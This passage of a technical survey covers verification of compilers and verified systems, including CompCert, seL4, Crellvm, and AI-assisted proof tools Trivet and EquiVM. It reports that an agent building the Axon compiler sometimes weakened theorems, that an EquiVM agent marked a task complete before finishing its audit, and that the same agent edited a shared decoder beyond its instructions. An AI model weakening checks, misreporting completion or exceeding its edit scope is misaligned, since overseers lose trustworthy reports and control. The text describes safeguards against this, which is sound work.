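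Berger and colleagues wrote one set of definitions for ARM instructions by hand and generated another from a machine-readable specification that ARM publishes. Testing revealed numerous bugs in the handwritten definitions, while the generated ones were almost entirely correct from the start. They had no machine-readable specification for the calling rules, and they worry about missed faults there because they are not certain that their list of properties to check is complete.

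With a limit of ten minutes per function, arm-tv timed out on 3.1% of functions from LLVM's tests and 40% of those from SPEC CPU 2017, a collection of real programs. It found no bugs when checking the SPEC programs. Most of the bugs it found came from randomly generated or altered programs, so it depended on another tool to supply inputs that exposed them.

### Crellvm: a proof from the optimizer

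Three years before Alive2, Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Crellvm*, had applied Rinard's credible compilation to LLVM. They added code to the optimizer that writes a proof for each change, and verified the checker for these proofs in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Suppose a pass makes this change:

```
before:  x = a + 1  ...  y = x + 2
after:   x = a + 1  ...  y = a + 3
```

The optimizer records the fact x = a + 1, the range of lines where it holds, and the arithmetic rule that turns (a + 1) + 2 into a + 3. The checker confirms that the first line establishes the fact and that no later line in that range changes it. It then applies the rule to show that y has the same value in both versions, without a search that could run out of time.

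Crellvm revealed four bugs that had been in LLVM for seven or eight years. Two of them had the same cause. LLVM treated two calculations of the same address as interchangeable, although one was undefined if the address fell outside its object. Substituting that one made some programs less well defined, but no later pass exploited this, so the compiled programs still ran correctly and testing them could not have exposed these bugs.

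Another of the four shows why it matters to verify the checker's rules. One LLVM pass wrongly assumed that evaluating a constant expression can never cause undefined behaviour, but such an expression can contain a division by zero. Kang and colleagues had copied the assumption into one of their checker's rules, so the checker would have accepted the faulty optimization. They noticed the mistake only when they tried to prove the rule correct. They still left 202 rules about arithmetic unproved, and these remained in the trusted base.

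In a run on 5.3 million lines of C, Crellvm validated 74% of 2.2 million changes. Almost all of the rest were changes it did not support. Only 463 changes failed the check, all because of real compiler bugs. The optimizations took about 4 minutes of processor time. Checking the proofs took about 49 hours, and writing and reading the files took even longer. Necula's checks had taken only about four times as long as the passes they checked.

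The proof-writing code also needs maintenance. Moving Crellvm to a newer LLVM version took two days, plus five more to repair one proof that no longer worked. The proof-writing code was about 40% as long as the compiler code for two major optimizations, but almost twice as long for a large collection of small arithmetic optimizations. Kang and colleagues thought an SMT solver would be the better choice for the latter.

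### Trivet: a language model fills the gaps in a proof

Trivet, which Liao and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to write the proofs, so nobody has to add proof-writing code to the compiler. An ordinary program first writes a Lean theorem stating that the new function refines the old one, together with an outline of its proof. The outline treats undefined behaviour and poison as separate cases. If the old function has undefined behaviour, any new behaviour is acceptable, and the program completes that case itself. It leaves gaps where the proof needs an argument specific to this optimization, such as showing that two formulas always give the same value. The model fills these gaps and uses Lean's error messages to correct its attempts.

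At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample. If it proposes one, an ordinary program uses Lean to calculate both results and prove that refinement fails. Trivet reports whichever answer Lean accepts first.

It accepts a proof of correctness only if four conditions hold:

1. Lean's kernel accepts the completed proof.
2. The proof does not contain `sorry` or `admit`, which are placeholders for missing steps.
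3. The proof depends only on Lean's standard axioms.
4. The definitions of the two functions and the statement of the theorem are unchanged.

The kernel check is not enough by itself, because a model could add an axiom that asserts the conclusion, and the kernel would accept a proof based on it. The model could also weaken the theorem, as the agent that wrote the Axon compiler sometimes did. The third and fourth conditions rule out both. A proof must pass all four conditions, so they work even if the model ignores its prompt, which also tells it not to change the theorem or the definitions.

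Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 optimizations, half correct and half incorrect, and it settled all but one. On 15 of the correct ones, which Alive2 could prove in less than a second each, Trivet took a median of 463 seconds. On 15 harder ones, Alive2 proved only 5 within two hours, while Trivet proved all 15 in 3 to 21 minutes each. Trivet can also prove an optimization for numbers of any bit width and, for some simple loops, any number of iterations, whereas Alive2 needs a fixed width and a limit on iterations.

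With the outline, the model proved all 60 of the correct optimizations that had no loops. Without it, the model proved 47, and the average cost for those 47 rose from $1.47 to $13.23.

The one unsettled case was an incorrect optimization that replaced a loop adding x to a total n times with the product x × n. The two give the same result for ordinary numbers, but if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop returns 0 without using x, while the multiplication returns poison. The model failed to find this counterexample in its five permitted attempts, although it refuted a version of the same optimization for numbers of any width. The failure reduced coverage somewhat but did not lead Trivet to accept a wrong optimization.

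The 148 cases do not show how often Trivet would succeed on ordinary programs. Liao and colleagues chose half of the loop-free, fixed-width cases because Alive2 struggled with them, and Trivet does not handle memory or floating-point numbers. At 463 seconds each, Trivet would also need 65 days to check the 12,200 changed pairs from SQLite one after another, even if it supported them all. It makes more sense to run an SMT solver first and use the model for cases where the solver times out.

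The four conditions protect the theorem from the model, but they do not show that the theorem describes LLVM correctly. Liao and colleagues started from an existing Lean definition of part of the IR and had to add immediate undefined behaviour and several missing operations. If one of those definitions were wrong, a proof could meet all four conditions even though the optimization breaks real programs.

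## CompCert, seL4 and verified distributed systems: the bugs that proofs left

Researchers have looked for bugs in several systems that have machine-checked proofs, and found almost none in the parts that the proofs cover. Most of the bugs were in unproved code next to those parts, and the rest were in specifications, formal models of processors and the tools that run the proofs. The systems are CompCert, a C compiler that Leroy proved correct; seL4, an operating system kernel; and three distributed systems, in which several servers cooperate to store data.

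### CompCert: a proof for each pass

Leroy's 2009 article covers CompCert's back end, which translates a simple language called Cminor into assembly code for PowerPC processors. A program goes through six intermediate languages. One pass chooses processor instructions, for example, and another assigns variables to registers. Leroy proved each pass correct in Coq and could combine the results into one theorem because refinement is transitive.

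For most passes, Leroy proved the converse of refinement, called *forward simulation*, which means that the compiled program can do whatever the source program does. This is easier to prove than refinement because the proof can follow the source program's execution step by step. However, if the source program prints 7, forward simulation ensures only that the compiled program can print 7, and it might also be able to print 8. Leroy therefore proved separately that the assembly language is deterministic, meaning that a program has only one possible behaviour for given inputs. Together, the two proofs ensure that the compiled program always prints 7.

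The theorem applies only to source programs without undefined behaviour. Anyone who wants a guarantee about the compiled program first has to rule out undefined behaviour in the source, by proof or with an analysis tool.

By 2018, CompCert had about 100,000 lines of Coq code and proof and had taken about six person-years of work, according to the Hasp Project's *Progress in Formal Verification of Compilers* (2024). Airbus is one of its industrial users. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use in control software for nuclear safety. Coq rechecks the proof whenever someone builds CompCert from source, and the platform's developers strictly avoid language extensions that the proof does not cover.

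### Unproved optimizers with proved checkers

A proof of a whole pass has to deal with the pass's algorithm, including parts that only affect speed. CompCert avoids this for register allocation. An unproved program decides which variables go in which registers, and a proved checker confirms that the result is safe. Two variables must not share a register while the program still needs both values, for instance. The checker needs the following theorem:

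For all programs S and C, if Validate(S, C) = true, then C refines S.

The theorem does not mention the optimizer, so C can come from any source. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler plus such a checker counts as a verified compiler, and gives two ways to combine them:

- **Stop with an error if the checker rejects C.** Any program that comes out has passed the check, so it refines S.
- **Return S unchanged if the checker rejects C.** Rinard's credible compilation does the same. It works if S and C are in the same language, because every program refines itself.

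With the second design, a false alarm costs only an optimization.

Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal verification of translation validators*, applied this idea to instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. They wrote checkers for two scheduling methods and proved both checkers correct in Coq. A scheduler might make this change:

```
before:  a = load p;  b = a + 1;   c = load q
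after:   a = load p;  c = load q;  b = a + 1
```

Loads are slow, and the new order lets the second one start while the first is still running. A checker can calculate the final values of the three variables in each version. If M stands for the contents of memory, both versions give a = M[p], b = M[p] + 1 and c = M[q], so the checker accepts the change. The check does not depend on why the scheduler changed the order.

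Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, note that these schedulers never became part of CompCert's releases. CompCert-KVX, a version for a Kalray processor, later added its own scheduling with proved checkers. The scheduler uses tables of how long each instruction takes, and the developers had to correct a few mistakes in them. On this processor, an instruction waits until its inputs are ready, so a wrong table makes programs slower but not incorrect.

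Connecting unproved code to a proof has a less obvious risk, because Coq assumes that a function called twice with the same argument returns the same result. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of an outside function that returns a counter that goes up by one with each call. Coq can prove that two calls return equal results, but the results differ when the program runs. A language model that samples its output can also return different results for the same input, so a proof about a program that calls one must allow for this. CompCert-KVX allows for differing results from some of its unproved functions. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no CompCert bug caused by this assumption.

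### What random testing found

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables and compared checksums of the program's variables at the end of each run. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. The comparison is valid only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and dependence on 52 kinds of choices that the standard leaves to the compiler.

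Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The bugs in GCC and LLVM were distributed as follows:

| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads the source code) | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end (optimizes the intermediate language) | 49 | 75 |
| Back end (produces machine code) | 17 | 74 |
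| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

The most common cause was a faulty check of whether an optimization was safe. For example, LLVM shortened "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3", which gives the wrong answer when x is 0. The change would be correct if 0 were less than −3. LLVM's safety check wrongly found that it was, because it compared the numbers as unsigned, which turns −3 into a very large positive number.

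The compilers' own tests had missed these bugs, although they ran much of the same code. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's test suite raised line coverage of GCC from 75.1% to only 75.6%. A test can run a faulty line many times without using the combination of inputs that exposes the fault.

In CompCert, Yang and colleagues found no middle-end bugs at all. They did find six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, in code that the proof did not cover. One affected this function:

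```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1, but the code CompCert generated returned 0.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction that reserves memory for a function stores the amount in a 16-bit field, but the model did not limit the amount to what fits. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction with the number −44,432, which is out of range, without violating its proof. The assembler, which turns assembly text into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. The team also found a handful of crashes.

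Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, including C's implicit conversions between number types. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code bugs, despite about six CPU-years of testing. This result does not cover floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory, because Csmith did not generate them.

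### CompCert's trusted base

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, describes three kinds of things in a trusted base: formal models, components without a formal model, and tools that check proofs. CompCert relies on all three. Monniaux and Boulmé examined them one by one and collected the bugs that developers and testers had found:

| Part of the trusted base | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Coq and the axioms CompCert adds to it | None known to affect CompCert, although Coq has had about one critical bug a year |
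| Translation of the Coq code into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | None known to cause wrong code |
| Unproved parts of the front end | Two, in unusual programs |
| Formal models of processors | A few subtle ones |
| Expansion and printing of assembly instructions | Most of the bugs |
| Assembler, linker and compatibility with other compilers' code | None reported |

CompCert's proof ends at a data structure that lists instructions. Unverified OCaml code then replaces some entries in that list with several real instructions each, and prints the program as text. In CompCert-KVX, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result for every bit. Few programs use "nand", and the developers found the bug only by compiling random programs. In another bug, the code for copying blocks of memory on four kinds of processor checked incorrectly whether two values were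 in the same register, and the compiler gave no warning.

Some mistakes had not yet caused harm. The expanded code uses certain registers for temporary values, and a separate file lists the registers that each operation overwrites. On several processors the list was incomplete. The compiled programs still worked because CompCert did not keep anything it needed in the unlisted registers. But if a developer had added an optimization that used those registers, CompCert would have generated wrong code even if the optimization had been proved correct.

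In another case, the model of the processor followed the manual but was still wrong. The KVX processor has a load instruction that returns 0 instead of crashing when the address is invalid, and CompCert-KVX's model included this rule. However, CompCert treats any address outside the program's own blocks of memory as invalid, while the processor treats only addresses outside the much larger pages assigned by the operating system as invalid. Just past the end of a block, the model predicted 0, but the processor would return whatever was stored there. The developers corrected the model so that it no longer specified a particular value.

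CompCert also assumes that `malloc` always succeeds, so in theory a proved optimization could delete a program's check for running out of memory. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no CompCert optimization that does this.

Monniaux and Boulmé blame most of the bugs on tedious code, missing tests and the difficulty of keeping two files consistent, all of which ordinary software engineering can address. They note that academic researchers have often concentrated on removing the axioms and the translation to OCaml from the trusted base, although neither had caused a known bug in CompCert. They would prioritize checking CompCert's models of assembly code and calling conventions against real machines. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, ran official conformance tests on their formal model of the virtual machine that runs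 programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

### seL4: from a specification to machine code

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and lets programs communicate. Its proof connects four descriptions of the kernel:

1. security properties, such as limits on what each program can access
2. an abstract specification of what the kernel does
3. a more detailed design
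4. about 9,500 lines of C code

The design refines the abstract specification, and the C code refines the design, so the properties proved about the specification also hold for the C code. The proof is more than 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, or over 20 lines for each line of C.

Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, extended this chain from the C code to the machine code. Slides for the paper by Sewell and colleagues list what the original proof had assumed to be correct:

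- the C compiler, GCC
- assembly code embedded in the kernel
- the hardware
- the code that manages the hardware
- the code that starts the kernel
- virtual memory

The seL4 researchers first compiled the kernel with CompCert, but were not satisfied. CompCert's proof is written in Coq and seL4's in Isabelle/HOL, and each uses its own definition of C. An operating system has to break some rules of the C standard to control the machine, and the two definitions might disagree in those places. Both proofs could then be correct without guaranteeing anything about the combined system.

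Instead, Sewell and colleagues checked the output of an unmodified version of GCC in four steps:

1. They took the formal description of the C code that the seL4 proof already used, and converted it into a graph of simple operations. They proved that this conversion preserves the meaning.
2. A tool translated the machine code into mathematical functions, using a detailed formal model of ARM processors. For each function, it also produced a proof that the function matches the machine code.
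3. They converted these functions into graphs of the same kind.
4. Two SMT solvers checked each machine-code function against the corresponding C function.

For example, GCC compiles a C function that returns (i + j) / 2 into an addition and a shift by one bit to the right. If i and j are in the registers r0 and r1, the tool in step 2 produces:

avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1

Here >>> stands for the shift, and addition wraps around at 32 bits. The solvers must show that both formulas give the same result for all unsigned numbers.

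The checker handles loops by relating the variables of the two versions and using induction, as Necula's validator did. The induction proof took one attempt for 33 of the 43 loops and an average of 15 attempts for the other 10.

This method does not depend on either tool following the C standard. If the program that turned the C code into a formal description had translated part of it incorrectly, the machine code would pass the check only if it matched the incorrect translation. If it passed, everything proved about the description would still be true of the machine code. The CompCert route lacked this advantage because it relied on two separately written definitions of C.

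The results depended on how strongly GCC optimized the code:

| | Level O1 | Level O2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of C and machine-code functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 (90%) | 145 (64%) |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Aborted | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At O1, the method succeeded for every function that the original seL4 proof covered. At O2, 60 of the 62 aborted pairs involved operations that control the hardware, which the original proof had left out. GCC had copied these operations into many of the functions that used them, so the method couldn't check those functions either. Excluding the aborted pairs, the success rate at O2 is 89%. Most of the 18 failures involved loops that GCC had restructured. seL4 runs 15 to 20% slower at O1 than at O2, depending on the operation.

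Sewell and colleagues found no bugs in GCC. This is weak evidence that GCC is reliable, because the seL4 team had already worked around every compiler bug it knew of by rearranging code, choosing suitable GCC versions and switching off some options.

Sewell and colleagues found mismatches between what GCC assumed and what the kernel proof had established. For example, GCC assumes that a program does not use the same memory for two incompatible types of data. The proof had not addressed this rule, and seL4 breaks it when clearing memory for reuse. They strengthened the formal description where the rule held and made an exception where it did not. They also made small changes to the kernel so that the checker could handle it, such as replacing types whose size the compiler may choose.

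GCC was no longer in the trusted base, but the SMT solvers and the unproved conversion in step 3 now were. Sewell (2014), in *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, tried to reproduce the check inside a proof assistant but did not complete his example. The 600 lines of assembly code and the operations that control the hardware also remained unproved, and the proof still assumed that the machine code would load into memory correctly.

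### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These research systems keep copies of data on several servers. Their protocols have to keep the copies consistent when messages arrive late or in the wrong order, and programmers often make mistakes in implementing them. All three systems have machine-checked proofs that their implementations are correct. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed the code and also ran it with deliberate disturbances, such as duplicated messages and interrupted disk writes. They found 16 bugs:

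| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Glue code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The glue code, called the shim layer, connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. One bug in Verdi's shim layer made it erase the old snapshot of its data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi also used spaces and line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a user's text contained them, so a user could hide a second command inside the first.

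One of these 11 bugs was in code that Coq had generated from a proved function. When a server rejoined after missing more than 500,000 requests, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed the server. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The bug in IronFleet's specification concerned repeated requests. If a client gets no answer and sends "add 1" again, the server should add 1 only once. IronFleet did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the guarantee they were proving. They added a comment to the code saying so. In Chapar, an example program contained a check that could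 never fail because it repeated a condition the program had just tested.

A bug in IronFleet's tools could make the build program accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The build program checked the verifier's output for errors. If the underlying solver crashed, the verifier still printed a line reporting zero errors, followed by a message about the crash, but the build program stopped reading before the crash message. Another of the 16 bugs triggered this one, because IronFleet's download included the wrong libraries for the solver, so the solver always crashed. An agent's scaffold could make the same mistake when it runs a proof assistant or a test suite and reads the result.

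Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Some tests run the glue code without the proved part. Others check that the verifier rejects a program that should fail. To find gaps in a specification, a tool disables random parts of the implementation and reruns the verifier. If the program still passes, the specification may not require the disabled part. This can be slow, since the tool needed an average of 8,015 attempts to find the missing requirement by disabling parts of one IronFleet function, though only 18 with another.

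### Where the remaining faults gather

In CompCert and the distributed systems, most of the bugs were at the boundary between proved and unproved parts. The proofs assume things about the unproved parts, such as that a disk write is never left half finished, but do not check these assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues observe that the components at this boundary typically have a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. Testing them thoroughly is therefore much less work than testing the whole system.

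The pattern partly depends on where the researchers looked. Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to test optimizers and acknowledge that it is poor at finding departures from the C standard, so it may have missed other bugs in CompCert's front end.

None of these studies measures how often a proved system fails in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues measured error rates for unverified compilers on a million random programs. GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code for 0.0054% of them, and LLVM 2.8 for 0.0002%. These rates don't apply to ordinary programs, and developers had already fixed many bugs that Csmith had revealed. For CompCert, the team reports only that its later tests found no wrong code. If n random programs reveal no fault, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about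 3/n, and it applies only to programs generated in the same way.

Monniaux and Boulmé write that CompCert's releases have "many orders of magnitude" fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. Testing with Csmith showed a smaller gap. It found eight bugs and a handful of crashes in CompCert, 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. But most of the testing went into GCC and LLVM, and CompCert performs fewer optimizations, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the proof.

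Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Eight months of searching found no protocol bugs in the proved systems, which supports the view that proofs prevent them. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unproved systems have many more features and users, and because the researchers took those systems' bugs from existing reports instead of searching the code themselves.

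## EquiVM: a proof for each compiled smart contract, written by an AI agent

CompCert's proof covers the compiler itself, but EquiVM leaves the compiler unproved and has an AI agent write a proof for each compiled program. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou built it for smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control large sums of money. Programmers write most of them in Solidity, and a compiler named solc turns the source code into bytecode, the instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) executes.

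Smart contracts suit this approach because nobody can change a contract's bytecode after deployment, so one proof lasts as long as the contract. Ethereum also limits the bytecode to 24,576 bytes, which keeps the programs small. Solc has had publicly documented bugs that produced wrong code, and Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou know of no fully verified compiler for an EVM language.

### The specification and the theorem

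The specification is itself a program, written in a language called Stele that resembles Solidity. Consider a contract that records how many tokens each address owns. In Solidity, the function for sending tokens is:

```
function transfer(address to, uint256 value) external returns (bool) {
    require(balanceOf[msg.sender] >= value);
    balanceOf[msg.sender] -= value;
    balanceOf[to] += value;
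    return true;
}
```

If the sender owns too few tokens, `require` makes the call *revert*, which means that it fails and undoes all its changes. The Stele version differs in one line:

```
balanceOf[to] = (balanceOf[to] + value) is uint256;
```

Numbers in Stele have no size limit, and `is uint256` makes the call revert if the sum does not fit in 256 bits. The behavior of the Solidity line depends on the compiler version. Before version 0.8, a sum that was too large wrapped around to a small number, and since then the call reverts. Suppose the recipient already has 2²⁵⁶ − 1 tokens and receives one more. Bytecode from an old compiler would set the balance to 0, while the Stele program would revert. That bytecode does not refine the specification, so the agent could not complete a proof.

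The theorem covers every call to the contract, from any state of the blockchain and with any amount of *gas*, the fee that a caller supplies to pay for computation. For each call, one of the following must hold:

- The bytecode runs out of gas.
- The bytecode and the specification both succeed, return the same data and leave every account in the same state.
- Both fail. An attempt to change data during a read-only call counts as a separate kind of failure, and the two must agree on that too.

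Contracts often call other contracts whose code nobody knows in advance. Stele runs the called contract's bytecode through the same formal model of the EVM that the theorem uses for the calling contract. The theorem therefore holds whatever code the contract calls, including hostile code.

### From source code to proof

The work passes through four artifacts, each with its own checker:

| Artifact | Producer | Checker |
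|---|---|---|
| Bytecode | The compiler, usually with the project's own settings | Comparison with the deployed contract, if there is one |
| Specification | A script translates the source code, and the agent fills the gaps | Random tests that compare the specification with the bytecode, then the agent's own audit of the bytecode |
| Theorem and proof outline | Scripts | Lean confirms that they are well formed |
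| Proof | The agent | Lean checks the proof and reports any gaps, followed by an inspection of its axioms |

As in Trivet, ordinary programs write the theorem and the agent only fills in the proof. The agent uses a library of 2,600 theorems, including at least one for each EVM instruction. It chains these theorems to follow the bytecode from one instruction to the next. For stretches of bytecode without branches, scripts do the chaining in advance. Each theorem allows for running out of gas, so the proof handles this once instead of after every instruction. Rewriting two early proofs with the library shortened one from 2,868 lines to 1,203 and the other from 2,390 to 493.

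The compiler, the scripts and the agent are outside the trusted base. A mistake in the specification can make the proof fail, but it cannot make Lean accept a false statement about the bytecode. The trusted base includes the EVM model, the definition of refinement, Lean's kernel and Lean's compiler. Lean's compiler is needed because some calculations on long byte sequences are too large for the kernel, so Lean runs them as compiled code and accepts the results as axioms. Trivet's rules would not allow this.

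### Time, tokens and prompts

Agents have proved 35 contracts with EquiVM, and Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured the work on nine of them in detail. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. The token counts below are in millions and cover only the proofs. "Cached" input is text the model had already processed.

| Contract | Source lines | Specification time | Proof time | Prompts (specification + proof) | Tokens (new input / cached / output) |
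|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (wallet) | 657 | not measured | 18h 14m | – + 2 | 7.9 / 293 / 1.4 |
| EAS (registry of signed statements) | 715 | 4h 08m | 22h 10m | 16 + 2 | 11.6 / 509 / 2.5 |
| Attester (example that uses EAS) | 112 | not measured | 6h 09m | – + 2 | 2.5 / 88 / 0.5 |
| Morpho Blue (lending) | 503 | 0h 59m | 14h 11m | 1 + 1 | 7.8 / 294 / 1.4 |
| Comet (lending) | 891 | 1h 24m | 25h 40m | 5 + 6 | 13.3 / 437 / 2.4 |
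| Uniswap v3 pool (exchange) | 1,611 | 5h 12m | 30h 17m | 4 + 1 | 13.5 / 659 / 3.7 |
| Uniswap v4 pool manager (exchange) | 2,038 | 1h 32m | 27h 09m | 2 + 1 | 14.7 / 622 / 3.4 |
| LlamaLend vault (lending) | 397 | 1h 02m | 9h 16m | 1 + 1 | 3.7 / 159 / 0.8 |
| MetaMorpho (lending) | 1,305 | 2h 35m | 34h 30m | 6 + 5 | 19.7 / 699 / 3.7 |

The nine proofs took 188 hours and used 95 million tokens of new input, 3.8 billion of cached input and 20 million of output. They contain about 944,000 lines, or 115 for each line of source code, and scripts generated just over half of the lines. Checking a finished proof is much faster than writing it. Lean takes 46 minutes to check the Uniswap v3 proof, the slowest of the nine, which took the agent 30 hours to write.

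Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou paid $400 for the evaluation, which they finished within one billing month using two ChatGPT subscriptions at $200 a month each. This flat fee does not show what the same tokens would cost at a metered price, and it excludes the human work of building the framework. Together, the nine contracts have about as much source code as the operating system kernel seL4, whose proof took 20 person-years according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). But a kernel is much harder to verify than nine separate contracts, and EquiVM's agents started with a library that already covered much of the reasoning.

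People had to step in much more often during specification than during proof. For the seven contracts with measurements of both stages, the specifications took 17 hours and 35 prompts, about one prompt every half hour, while the proofs took 163 hours and 17 prompts, about one every ten hours. The prompt counts understate the human contribution because a single prompt can contain a lot of guidance. The only prompt for Morpho Blue's specification was a page of instructions that explained, for example, how to model its signature checks and token transfers.

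Some interruptions came from OpenAI's cybersecurity filter, which repeatedly misclassified the work as an attack and cut off eight turns in a row on the EAS specification.

The agents proved all 35 contracts that the team tried, but this result is not an estimate of how they would do on new ones. The team proved 26 smaller contracts with earlier versions of EquiVM and designed parts of the library around what those proofs needed.

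### What checking the specification caught

Each specification went through between 1,325 and 4,025 random tests before the agent audited it. These checks caught several kinds of mismatch.

The translated specification often performed a check earlier than the bytecode did. In an ordinary call this may make no difference, because a failure undoes all changes. In a read-only call, however, the two can fail in different ways. For example, EAS accepts a list of requests. If a read-only call contains a valid request followed by a malformed one, the bytecode starts processing the first and fails when it tries to write to storage. The specification read the whole list first and failed on the malformed request.

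The compiler, solc, inserts checks that do not appear in the source code, such as whether memory has room for a new array. The specification has to include these checks, or it will succeed where the bytecode reverts.

The data sent with a call can contain pointers to other parts of the same data. EAS's bytecode treats these pointers as signed numbers, so it reads 2²⁵⁶ − 32 as −32 and jumps to an earlier part of the input. The specification treated them as unsigned and rejected the call. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou had the agent add a mode to the specification's decoder that copies what the bytecode does.

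In its audits, the agent found and reproduced a known compiler bug in both EAS and MetaMorpho that the random tests had missed. When a contract replaces an array in storage, the bytecode is supposed to erase the old contents. Some versions of solc calculate the end of the old array with arithmetic that can wrap around. When it does, the erasing loop stops immediately and the old data survives.

Because of the compiler bug, the team recompiled EAS and MetaMorpho with newer versions of solc. The proofs for these two contracts therefore apply to the corrected bytecode, not to the deployed versions, which came from compilers with the bug. For five of the nine contracts, the proved bytecode matches a deployed contract except for values set at deployment and, for Comet, a hash of the compiler's metadata.

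The audit is a model's judgement, and no automatic check required the agent to complete it before moving on. The agent working on EAS marked its task as complete before finishing the audit. A person discovered this by asking whether the specification was ready for the proof, and then gave the agent a new goal. A scaffold could require a written finding for every block of bytecode before the next stage starts. This would confirm that the agent had produced an audit, but not that the audit was correct.

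The same agent also changed the shared decoder more than it had been told to, and the person supervising it had to restrict its edits to the new mode. The theorem's meaning depends on the decoder, as do other contracts' proofs. Trivet can reject a proof that comes with altered definitions, but EquiVM sometimes has to correct definitions that are wrong, so someone has to decide which changes to allow.

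### Faults that surfaced during the proofs

Comet's specification had gone through 3,625 random tests and an audit, but they missed two problems that the agent found while working on the proof. After 21 hours, it reported that one of Comet's functions uses more memory with each pass through a loop. With enough gas, the bytecode would eventually fail the compiler's memory check, while the Stele program, which has no memory limit, would succeed. An hour later, the agent found that the two also read a list of addresses differently.

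The proofs for Safe and Attester stopped within three hours because of a fault in the EVM model. When a program read 264 bytes or more from memory, the model returned no data. The specification kept the full data, so their results did not match and the agents could not continue. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou corrected the model and told the agents to download the new version.

This fault was found because it affected only one side of the comparison. Stele also relies on the EVM model, for instance when it runs the code of other contracts, so a proof could still succeed if both sides shared a fault. The model passed Ethereum's conformance tests, which are evidence of its correctness independent of the proofs.

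### Repairing a proof after a change

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou used Safe to measure what it takes to keep a proof up to date. They reverted the source code to an earlier version, then reapplied the changes one at a time, and had an agent repair the proof at each step. They also tried two changes to the compiler's settings. The original proof had taken more than 18 hours.

| Change | Source lines added / removed | Proof lines added / removed | Prompts | Time |
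|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to an earlier version | 11 / 58 | 3,216 / 3,917 | 1 | 1h 41m |
| Forward, first change | 24 / 10 | 2,468 / 2,445 | 1 | 44m |
| Forward, second change | 28 / 0 | 2,821 / 2,020 | 1 | 39m |
| Forward, third change | 6 / 1 | 1,781 / 1,431 | 1 | 1h 23m |
| Optimizer favours low gas use over small code | 0 / 0 | 2,380 / 2,221 | 1 | 28m |
| Other compilation pipeline | 0 / 0 | 11,437 / 7,501 | 14 | 11h 03m |

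In the first five rows, most of the edits only update the positions of instructions that have moved, and the agent needs new reasoning only where the program's behaviour has changed. The last row covers a switch to solc's newer pipeline, which translates the source code through an intermediate language. This pipeline arranges functions differently and generates new code for reading inputs and reserving memory, so the agent had to write a largely new proof.

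The switch also changed the specification in six places, all involving checks that the compiler inserts, although the source code stayed the same. A Stele specification therefore describes one compiled version of a contract, and a team that changes compilers may have to review both the specification and the proof again.

These figures come from a single contract and a few small edits. They suggest that rechecking an artifact after each revision is practical when most of the old proof still applies. If an agent rewrites the whole program at every attempt, the work required would probably be closer to that of a new proof.

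### What a proved contract can still do

The theorem leaves out several things that matter to people who use contracts:

- **Gas.** It does not limit how much a call costs. A function could become so expensive that no block on the blockchain has room for it, and the contract would still refine its specification.
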